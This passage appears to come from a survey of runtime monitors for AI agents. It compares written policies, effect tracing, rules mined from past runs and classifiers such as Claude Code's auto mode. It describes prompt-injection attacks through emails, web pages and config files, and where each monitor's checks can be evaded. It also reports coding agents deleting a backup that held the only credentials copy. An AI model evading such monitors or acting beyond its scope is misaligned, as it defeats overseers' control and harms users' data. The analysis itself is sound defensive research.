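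In a small trial with 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion averaged 12.2, but it let the agent follow a planted email's instruction to forward messages. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in her urgent emails.

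That exception points to a limitation that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model that writes the policy cannot read the email, so it cannot determine what to permit.

### Letting the policy change during the task

Progent deals with this by revising the policy as the agent learns more. People write fixed general rules, such as a company's ban on a particular tool, and a model writes the rest from the request and the list of tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Prohibitions override permissions, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows.

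Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes also permitting the agent to read email, look up the account and post. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes restricting posts to that account. If one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction, the model might also propose permitting the action in that instruction.

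The to-do list and the planted instruction both reach the agent in an email, and both call for new permissions. Progent doesn't rely on a model to tell them apart. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A revised policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, decides which it is. Narrowings take effect automatically and expansions need approval, so the agent cannot gain a permission unless the user, or a setting the user chose, approves it.

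Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to divert agents from office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of runs without a defence, and in 2.5% when a model wrote a policy from the request and never revised it. Allowing revisions lowered the rate to 1.0%, even though the test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the agent's permissions. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a careful user would have few to review.

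No attacks succeeded with a human reviewer, but the test assumed that the reviewer would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, which comes close to assuming the result.

### ActGov: fixed rules applied to extracted facts

When a model writes a new policy for each request, the policy gets no expert review unless the user provides one. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead have a model draft the rules before deployment, then a solver check them and an administrator confirm them. The rules then stay fixed, and only the facts they apply to change from one call to the next.

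The policy has three layers:

- Task permissions set a baseline, which is the smallest set of tools and resources that the user's task needs. The monitor denies any call outside it.
- Hard invariants are further security rules that apply in every task. One denies a deletion if the task gives no authority to delete anything. Another denies a call whose target came from planted text.
- Procedural obligations cover doubtful cases, such as a recipient that the agent's model generated by itself. They require approval or a further check before the call can proceed.

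To apply the rules, the monitor must reduce the request, the trace and the proposed call to facts that each have a short list of possible values. It can compute many of these facts directly, such as whether a tool sends data outwards. For a few, it needs a language model to select a value from the list. An argument's origin, for example, can be recorded as named by the user, taken from a trusted document for the task, implied by the task's context, taken from untrusted planted content, generated by the agent's model, or unknown. The monitor combines the facts using AND, OR and NOT, and the rules determine the verdict, so the language model that extracts the facts never decides whether to allow a call.

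Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to the address on a supplier's web page, where someone has planted a second address in a comment. If the agent chooses the second address, the task permissions don't stop it, because the task requires sending email. The protection depends on the model labelling the address as planted content. If the model decides that the address follows from the task's context, the rules may allow the email. Confining the model to extracting facts limits the kinds of mistake it can make, but a wrong fact can still produce a wrong verdict.

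The solver's check has a similar limit. For each security requirement A, it searches for a combination of facts r and a verdict v that the policy permits but that violates A:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

If no such combination exists, the policy meets the requirement for every possible set of facts. This is a strong guarantee about the rules, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of the facts or any requirement nobody wrote down.

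### How ActGov performed

Zhang, Peng and colleagues used AgentDojo, which has 629 attack cases, and AgentDyn, which combines 60 user tasks with 28 planted goals into 560 cases. AgentDyn is harder for rules because the agent often has to take the target of an action from a web page or message, as in the illustration above. The researchers divided each benchmark's cases into two halves. On one half, GPT-5.5 drafted the policy and refined it over ten rounds with human review. They then froze the policy and tested it on the other half with four agent models. These are the results for AgentDyn:

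| Agent model | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | ActGov | Progent | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | ActGov | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 21.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

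On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% of attacks without a defence. The agents already resisted most attacks on both benchmarks, so ActGov had few left to stop. On AgentDyn, ActGov did not reduce the share of tasks that Qwen3.6-flash completed, but it reduced DeepSeek-v4-pro's share by almost 17 percentage points. On AgentDojo, the reductions ranged from 4 to 14 points.

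The comparison with Progent favours ActGov, because ActGov's policy had ten rounds of refinement on half of the same benchmark. The advantage may be larger still. The researchers split the benchmark by pairs of tasks and attacks, and the completion rates on AgentDyn are all whole multiples of 1/60, which suggests that they measured completion on all 60 tasks, including those used to develop the policy. On AgentDojo, where tasks are more predictable, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov with one of the four models, DeepSeek-v4-pro (81.6% compared with 75.5%).

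ActGov did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. A policy developed on AgentDojo stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the tasks under it, compared with 60.0% under AgentDyn's own policy. With AgentDyn's policy on AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. Only eight of the 19 rules in the published catalogue are active on both benchmarks. Some of the others are specific to one kind of work, such as a rule against reading a bank balance after a payment unless the task calls for it.

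### Tether: judging a command by its effects

Progent and ActGov both rely on knowing what a tool call will do. This is reasonable for an email tool, whose arguments include the recipient. But coding agents do much of their work through a shell, where a command can start a script that reads some files, changes others and contacts a server, and the command's text may not show any of this.

Tether therefore runs each command before deciding whether to let its effects stand:

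1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, read or write data, or make a connection.
3. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
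4. It checks the actions against the policy, using sensitivity labels that it keeps for every file.
5. If the policy allows all the actions, it makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

In the example that Sistla and colleagues use, an agent may send status reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but must not send out the company's inventory of servers. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive and the report with the label Public. Writing σ(f) for the label of file f, the rule for uploads is:

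allow upload(f, destination) only if σ(f) is Public.

The agent then proposes three commands.

| Command | Action that Tether infers | Report's label beforehand | Verdict | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload from report to GitHub | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from inventory to report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
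| Upload the report | Upload from report to GitHub | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, like the pump signals at SWaT, so a monitor that checked only the command would have to allow both or deny both. Tether can distinguish them because the label records the relevant fact from the trace, that the report now contains the inventory.

The label also passes through any number of intermediate copies. Rules that search a log of past events can recognise a single copy, but they either need a new pattern for each extra step or also block harmless uploads.

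The agent itself has a label, T, for what it has read. The operator ⊔ gives the more restrictive of two labels. When the agent reads a file f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f), and when it then writes to a file g, that file's label becomes σ(g) ⊔ T. The agent therefore cannot remove the inventory's label by reading the inventory and retyping it in another file.

System calls don't show exactly which data went where. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether therefore treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the two are unrelated. This avoids missing a transfer but causes some false alarms.

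The policy is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees that hold for any sequence of actions, however long. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches an agent that started with no Secret data. The proofs cover the actions Tether infers, so they depend on Tether inferring those actions correctly, which the team could test but not prove. The team had an agent look for ways round the monitor in ten tasks, and fixed the gaps it found. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

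### What Tether's detection rate leaves out

The main test used recorded runs from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering in simulated production systems. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its ordinary one, while in the benign runs it had only the ordinary one. For comparison, the team tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges each proposed action. The researchers work at Google and Google DeepMind, so they were comparing their own system with a competitor's.

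| Benchmark | Monitor | Adversarial runs stopped | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
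| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

These runs are the ones left after the team excluded those that needed an outside service it couldn't imitate, those it couldn't replay from start to finish, and those with background processes or database operations, whose effects Tether doesn't yet model. The team also excluded attacks whose harm lies only in the meaning of a permitted action, such as a malicious change to code the agent was allowed to edit.

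Sistla and colleagues don't give the number of excluded runs. They report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would require a model to interpret their content. A stricter policy that blocked background processes and databases outright could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all the runs the team could replay or only of those outside the main test. If they are percentages of all replayable runs, the main test covered at most 35.5% of them on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% on LinuxArena. Otherwise, its coverage can't be calculated from the paper's figures.

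Either way, the perfect detection rate is partly a result of how the attacks were selected. The test excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges, so Tether could miss an attack only through a gap in its rules or its tracing. The selection also favours Tether over Auto Mode, which can at least try to interpret the excluded attacks. The stricter policy would let Tether cover more attacks, but it would also block ordinary work that uses a database, and the paper gives no false positive rate for it.

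The false positive rates may be optimistic too. The team refined its policy on benchmark traces until the policy no longer blocked too many benign runs, and doesn't describe testing the final version on separate runs. In 50 of the 74 false positives, the agent edited protected files when the task didn't call for it, for example while installing software. In another seven, it contacted a server that wasn't on the task's list. The team considers these 57 alarms justified. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file, which opens secret files whether or not the agent is trying to read them.

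Suppose attacks are rare and only 10 of 10,000 runs contain one. The monitor would catch all 10 but, at Tether's overall false positive rate of 4.7%, would also flag about 470 benign runs, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

### Turning a vague request into a correct rule

Even with reliable enforcement, someone has to turn each request into rules, though the request leaves most of the scope unstated. If people write the rules every time, the agent saves them little work, but if a model writes them, they may be wrong.

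Wang and colleagues measured how often, using rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. For coding agents, the rules caught 87.3% of risky programs. For driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. For the household robot, the paper gives a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which means that few of the alarms were false but that the rules missed 29% of the hazards. (It also describes 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is inconsistent with that recall.)

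Some of these rules were too narrow. Given examples of sensitive files, the model wrote a rule that protected those files but not similar ones. Other rules were too broad. When the researchers asked the model to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The researchers recommend more precise requirements, but then the person making the request has to work out exactly what the rule should cover.

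More recent work suggests that how a policy is generated matters a great deal. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested models on 372 written requirements about who may do what. A model that wrote the policy directly got fewer than one in six fully right, mostly because it produced no usable policy. Dividing the work into stages helped. Among the 77 requirements for which both methods produced a policy, five needed a condition about who owns the data. The direct method included it in two of the five and the staged method in all five. These requirements stated the permissions, which most requests to an agent don't.

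A second model can check the first one's work. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) inserted 650 errors into extracted rules, such as the wrong person or the wrong action, and then asked a model whether the original sentence supported each rule. The model found 94.6% of the errors. But this check can only compare a rule with the sentence it came from. If Alice doesn't say in her request which replies count as urgent, a model has nothing to check the rule about subject lines against.

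In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model writes data-flow rules for each task, guided by examples that the researchers corrected by hand. For the request "Summarize patient Jane Smith's recent visit", the model wrote a rule that the answer must not refer to other patients. The rule is sensible, but it could block a proper summary if her sister is also a patient and came up during the visit. The researchers acknowledge that the generated rules may be too strict in some cases and too loose in others.

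In several of these tests, generated policies were more often too strict than too loose. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues removed human review and had models refine the policy alone, attacks on AgentDyn still succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases. Without attacks, agents completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the policy, compared with 60.0% under the reviewed policy. Being too strict is the safer error, but people may switch off a monitor that blocks half of what they ask for.

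### How much of a policy tasks can share

Supporters of written rules reply that most of a policy need not come from the request. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) separates actions that an organisation can always forbid, such as deleting its live database, from actions that are acceptable in some sessions but not others. People can write rules against the first kind once, carefully, and apply them to every task. Progent's fixed rules work this way, because a policy that a model writes for a particular task cannot override what they forbid.

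Tether takes the idea furthest, using the same 24 rules for every task on both benchmarks. Only the labels and the lists of permitted files and servers varied, and the team set those from each task's description. Labelling an inventory of servers as sensitive is easier than writing a rule about uploads, and the label remains valid for the next task. A company may already classify its documents this way.

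But some of the translation remains, as labels and lists. The 57 alarms about unrequested edits and unlisted servers arose because the lists didn't cover what the agent did. Deciding whether the agent should have done it requires asking what the user wanted, which the shared rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

Shared rules can miss harmful actions, as in the case where coding agents, casually asked to tidy a directory, deleted a backup that held the only copy of some live credentials. Tether's benchmark policy blocks deletion only of files on a protected list, which are mostly system files. It would have let an agent delete the backup unless someone had already listed it, and nothing in the user's request would have prompted anyone to do so.

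## The case for mining rules from agents' past runs

Supporters of rule mining expect any written policy to have gaps, such as the backup left off the protected list because nobody foresaw that an agent would delete it. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue that comprehensive rules take a lot of manual work and still miss cases. They propose learning an agent's normal behaviour from the traces of its past runs, much as engineers learn a plant's normal behaviour from its log.

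Mining rules from an agent's past runs requires those runs to resemble one another. In principle, an agent can call its tools in any order, but Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, point out that companies usually deploy an agent for a specific purpose, which keeps its behaviour within a fairly small range. Their example is an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it. A written policy might permit both actions, but the combination is unusual, and an attacker might use it to steal a message and hide the theft. Software that had learned which actions normally follow each other could flag the pair even if nobody had forbidden it.

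### Daikon and likely invariants

Programmers have long mined rules from ordinary software. Daikon, a tool developed by Michael Ernst and others, examines records of a program's runs and reports conditions that appear always to hold. It fills in a fixed set of templates, such as "x is no greater than y", with the variables available at the start and end of each method (a named block of code), then discards every condition that the records contradict. The remaining conditions are called likely invariants, since a later run might still contradict them. Daikon also uses statistical tests to remove conditions that probably held by coincidence, a problem that rule miners for industrial plants handle with a support threshold.

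Daikon can find only conditions that its templates can express. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes a tool, Oca, that instead has a language model read the source code and propose conditions, then tests them by running the program. In one example, a method converts a value to a different type, but should return the value unchanged if its type is already suitable. Oca found that rule, while Daikon reported only that the method doesn't alter one of its helper objects, which is true but has little to do with the method's purpose.

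When the researchers inspected samples by hand, they found that 18% of Oca's invariants and 76% of Daikon's were false in general, although all had held in every test. Oca's invariants also exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, compared with 4 for Daikon's. Daikon's 76% error rate suggests that holding in every recorded run is weak evidence for a rule. A monitor that enforced such rules would raise a false alarm whenever the program broke one by doing something legitimate that the tests hadn't covered.

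### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

TraceAegis mines rules from agents' tool calls. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a clinic assistant that directs patients to the right departments. The assistant looks up the symptom keywords that the system accepts, passes the patient's symptoms to a triage tool that recommends departments, and fetches a checklist from each one. A gateway between the agent and its tools records every call, its arguments and its result. TraceAegis relies only on these records, because whoever runs the monitor may not have access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

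It works in five steps:

1. It assigns each tool to a level, based on the order of calls in past runs. Suppose a patient has ankle pain and psychological distress. One run calls the keyword tool, the triage tool, orthopaedics and then psychiatry, while another calls psychiatry before orthopaedics. A tool's level starts as its earliest position in any run, so both departments get level 3. Sharing a level means that their order doesn't matter. The software adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs.
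2. It splits each run into execution units, which are short paths with one tool from each level. The patient's run becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises the conditions attached to each kind of unit. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the combined rule is that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
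4. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and checks whether each unit has appeared before. A run that calls orthopaedics before the keyword tool fails this check.
5. If the structure is familiar, a language model compares the conditions in the new run with the learned rule. Suppose the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The sequence of tools is familiar, so the run passes the structural check, but foot pain doesn't match the symptoms that normally lead to that department.

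Splitting runs into units serves the same purpose as splitting a plant's data by operating stage, because a rule about orthopaedics may not hold for psychiatry. But TraceAegis has a looser standard of evidence than Feng and colleagues' miner, which allowed no exceptions. TraceAegis prompts the model to keep conditions that appear in most instances and drop the outliers. Oca tests its proposals against the log, but Liu and colleagues don't describe doing this with TraceAegis's rules.

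The final comparison is also lenient. Two sets of conditions match if any item in one is similar to an item in the other, such as "chest pain" and "chest discomfort", and an empty condition matches anything.

TraceAegis also checks only whether a run is consistent with itself and with past runs, without consulting the user's request. If the agent misread "foot pain" and gave the triage tool "ear pain", a referral to ear, nose and throat would look normal.

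### How well it detects abnormal runs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the clinic assistant and an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. The purchasing agent chooses equipment or services, then a small or large budget, and then a purchasing method. Each scenario has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal runs, the agent takes an unfamiliar path, for example by searching for sensitive files. In the other half, it takes a familiar path for the wrong reason, for example by referring a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

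The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of abnormal runs that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect monitor scores 1, and low precision or low recall lowers the score. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis scored 0.93 in one scenario and 0.96 in the other. The higher score is for purchasing in the paper's introduction but for the clinic in its detailed results. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B.

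| Scenario | Language model | F1, model alone | F1, TraceAegis | Unfamiliar paths flagged | Wrong reasons flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 143 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 | 0.932 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Purchasing | Gemma-3-27B | 0.512 | 0.739 | 150 of 150 | 64 of 150 |

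The mined rules helped both models. In purchasing, TraceAegis flagged every unfamiliar path with either model, but how well it detected wrong reasons depended heavily on which model made the comparison.

The paper gives no false positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other figures, which imply that each test used 300 normal runs. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis flagged about 10 normal runs in the clinic test (3%) and 21 in the purchasing test (7%). With Gemma, it flagged about 108 in the clinic test (36%). Half the test runs were abnormal, so precision would be lower in ordinary use, where abnormal runs are rarer.

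Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. In the clinic, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.908 without the learned conditions, and to 0.756 without the levels. The model scored 0.850 alone, so rules mined from unsplit runs lowered its score. Without the levels, for example, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule.

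A further test used an agent at a technology company that looks for security flaws in software. The agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses code, verifies its findings by running the code and then writes a report. The red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, hid instructions in a configuration file. Some made the agent write its report before verifying anything, and others replaced an ordinary link with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies (94.3%). The paper gives no false positive rate for this test, so the result shows only that the monitor seldom missed these attacks.

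The evidence comes from favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues defined two kinds of anomaly, designed a check for each and then built a benchmark from the same two kinds. All three agents also follow narrow, repetitive workflows. An agent that handles whatever its user asks would produce many legitimate paths that were new to the monitor.

### Mining the origins of values

The order of calls may reveal little if an attacker changes only what the calls contain. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers to recognise attacked sessions and measured how likely they were to rank an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers that had the tools' names and order but not the text of arguments and results scored about 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks, and adding the text raised the score to 0.89.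 The higher score may be inflated, because the attacked sessions all came from one agent model and the normal ones from eight, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by the model's style.

Agent-Sentry mines rules about provenance, which can connect a call to the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal wrote eleven simple tests by hand. One checks whether every sensitive value in a call appears word for word in the request, and another checks whether the current action has ever followed the previous one in normal runs. Software then searches past runs for combinations of test results that occurred only in normal calls or only in malicious ones. The monitor allows a new call that matches only normal combinations and blocks one that matches only malicious combinations. If the evidence is mixed, it compares the call's values with those in past normal runs, and if that doesn't settle the matter,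 it consults a language model.

On the researchers' own benchmark, this version allowed 89.3% of normal runs and blocked 95.3% of attacks, but the language model made 31% of the decisions. When a machine-learning classifier replaced the mined rules, the system allowed 96.4% of normal runs, blocked 96.8% of attacks and needed the language model for only 3.1% of decisions. Both versions learn from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, while the plant miners don't need labelled attacks. Both also allowed a smaller share of normal runs on another benchmark.

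### Mining what a tool should return

The agent monitor most similar to Daikon, described in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), checks the results that tools return. It is meant to catch silent failures, in which a tool returns something wrong in the expected format. An agent notices if a tool times out, but it may accept a negative price or a saved error page as fact.

Their software mines contracts, which are conditions that a tool's results should satisfy. It looks for a few general kinds:

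- A field repeats one of the call's arguments.
- A number is always positive.
- A category takes one of a small set of values.
- One number is a fixed linear function of another.
- One date never falls after another.

A condition must hold in every recorded example, with a minimum of two to four examples depending on the kind of condition. The examples are counted separately for each tool, so unlike a plant-wide support threshold, this minimum doesn't exclude rules for tools that agents rarely use. The software derived 15,041 conditions from 400 fault-free runs in under two seconds, without using a language model.

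If a result breaks a contract, the monitor attaches a note naming the broken condition and listing other tools the agent could try. It doesn't block anything. In a test on difficult tasks, the contracts flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of sound ones. In a separate experiment with four agent models and deliberately inserted faults, the notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%.

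Most of this improvement seems to come from the list of other tools. Notes without the list did no better than no monitor, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared the mined contracts with a simpler detector based only on the tools' published formats. One agent completed 13 of 80 tasks with no monitor, 21 with the simpler detector and 25 with mined contracts. The difference between the two detectors is small enough to be due to chance, though the mined contracts produced fewer notes (111 against 166).

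The contracts have the same limitation as Daikon's templates. When the researchers tested them on faults based on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the kinds of condition the software looks for, detection fell to about 46%. In one breakdown, the monitor flagged 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

Outcome Monitors also addresses a different problem from agents exceeding their scope. When a coding agent deletes the only copy of some credentials, the deletion tool works correctly and returns an ordinary confirmation. No contract is broken, because the fault is the agent's decision to call the tool.

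### What past runs leave out

Few researchers have tried to detect abnormal agent behaviour with mined signals. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and classed nine as detecting abnormal runs. Three of the nine rely on explicit signals such as timing, structure or repetition, and only two of those learn what is normal from past runs. The other six use language models to interpret a run in light of its task or safety requirements. These counts are only a rough guide, since the survey doesn't include TraceAegis and assigns each study to a single category.

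One obstacle may be the logs. The survey finds that they generally record each operation's inputs and outputs, but record permissions much less consistently. If a log doesn't record permissions, a miner can learn from it what agents usually did, but not the limits of their authority.

That would be enough if agents usually stayed within scope. Rule miners for industrial plants need only an attack-free log, because a plant that is working properly and not under attack does what its engineers intended. An attack-free log of an agent's runs can still include runs where the agent overstepped its scope. Agent-Sentry labels a run as normal if nothing the agent could read contained planted instructions, so it would label a run as normal even if the agent deleted too much on its own initiative. A miner that learned from the directory-tidying runs, in which most of the coding agents deleted the backup,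 would probably treat deleting old backups as part of tidying.

Someone could remove such runs from the log before mining, but they would first have to decide which actions were within scope, which is the same question that makes policies hard to write. Supporters of mining can reply that a bad deletion is easier to recognise afterwards than to foresee. This is plausible, but none of these studies measures how much work the review would take.

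### Which plant methods have an equivalent

*SAIN* showed the value of knowing a plant's operating stage, and *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) comes closest to recovering something similar for agents. It turns recorded runs into a compact state machine that maps which steps directly follow which others, and it needs no examples of forbidden behaviour. The researchers use the map to help agents remember workflows, to predict the next step, to predict failure and to stop failing runs early. State-aware invariants limit what a plant may do in a given state, but none of these uses sets such limits for an agent.

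| Method in plants | Nearest tested equivalent for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep conditions that have no exception in the log | Outcome Monitors | Covers tools' results, not the agent's choice of action |
| Learn separate rules for each stage | TraceAegis | Tested only on narrow workflows |
| Find hidden states in the data | *Automata from Agent Traces* | Predicts steps and failures, not departures from scope |
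| Have a language model propose rules, then test them on data | None known | Oca does this for ordinary programs |
| Tune the rules on separate normal data to limit false alarms | None known | The agent systems here use fixed thresholds or a model's judgement |
| Read the stages from the controller's program | None known | An agent's model usually chooses the next step as it goes |

Some agents do have a counterpart to the controller's program. The clinic assistant follows a workflow that its designers wrote in advance, so a monitor could take the permitted order of calls from that workflow and use past runs only to learn which symptoms lead to which department. That would be close to SAIN's method, but it would work only for agents whose designers had written such a workflow.

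## The case for a model that judges each action against the request

Written policies and mined rules have to exist before the agent acts, but users can ask for almost anything in ordinary language. Supporters of the third approach, in which a language model judges each action, argue that a monitor must be able to read the request to tell whether it covers the action.

Claude Code treats a force-push as destructive because it overwrites a project's shared history. According to Anthropic's documentation, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A fixed list of forbidden commands would have to block both or allow both. A policy written for each request could separate them, but a model would first have to read the request and predict every command the task might need. A model that judges each command when the agent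 proposes it doesn't have to make those predictions.

Researchers tried checking an agent's actions against the user's request before companies sold products that do so. Task Shield (2024) checked whether each instruction and tool call contributed to the user's goals. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, included an alignment check in which a model read the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent had abandoned the user's objective.

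The most widely used version is auto mode, a permission setting that Anthropic added to Claude Code in early 2026. Its launch documentation, quoted by software developer Simon Willison in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a separate classifier model that decides whether each action "matches what you asked for". By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

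### Three tiers and two stages

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and paid less attention to them over time. Some turned the prompts off altogether. Auto mode replaces the human approver with a model, but only for actions that could do real damage. It sorts actions into three tiers:

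- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and any commands the user has chosen always to allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these user rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project directory. These go ahead without review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect them later through version control, which records every change.
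- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the handing of work to another agent. The classifier judges each of these before it runs.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer, and actions that pass it run. If the filter flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs only occasionally. The classifier was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, regardless of which model the agent used. The rules don't depend on that model, and *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier.

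After a denial, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and consults the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

Auto mode also has a separate probe that scans the results of tool calls for planted instructions. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the result.

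### What the classifier reads

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose because that might mislead the classifier, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It removes tool results because attackers plant instructions in them. Suppose an agent reads a file containing instructions to send the project's passwords to a web address, and then tries to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent to an outside address.

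The classifier therefore cannot trace where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job called abc123 that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design helps the classifier resist planted text.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it could also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison. The second is still the most direct evidence that the request matters, because the engineers removed the request. It also shows that the request mostly supplies reasons to allow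 actions that would otherwise look dangerous, so a classifier that misreads the request will tend to allow too much.

The classifier's instructions include a strict rule about consent to counter this. Whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the user never chose that job and it may belong to someone else.

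The classifier checks each action against more than 20 block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. The block rules cover irreversible loss, data leaks, weakened security, the use of untrusted code or services, and changes that bypass review or affect other people. The classifier has to consider what an action would do, not just how the command is worded, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents.

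Agents sometimes pass part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. For the subagent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything the main agent delegated would look like a user request. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment at the handover, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's own words. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case text it read had misdirected it. If something looks wrong, auto mode attaches a warning to the results but does not discard them.

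### Where people write down the operational context

Users who ask an agent to upload a report seldom say which servers belong to the company, so auto mode gets such facts from its settings. By default, the classifier treats only the working directory and the online copies of the project that the user has already configured as trusted. It blocks uploads to the company's other repositories or to a team's cloud storage until somebody lists them as trusted.

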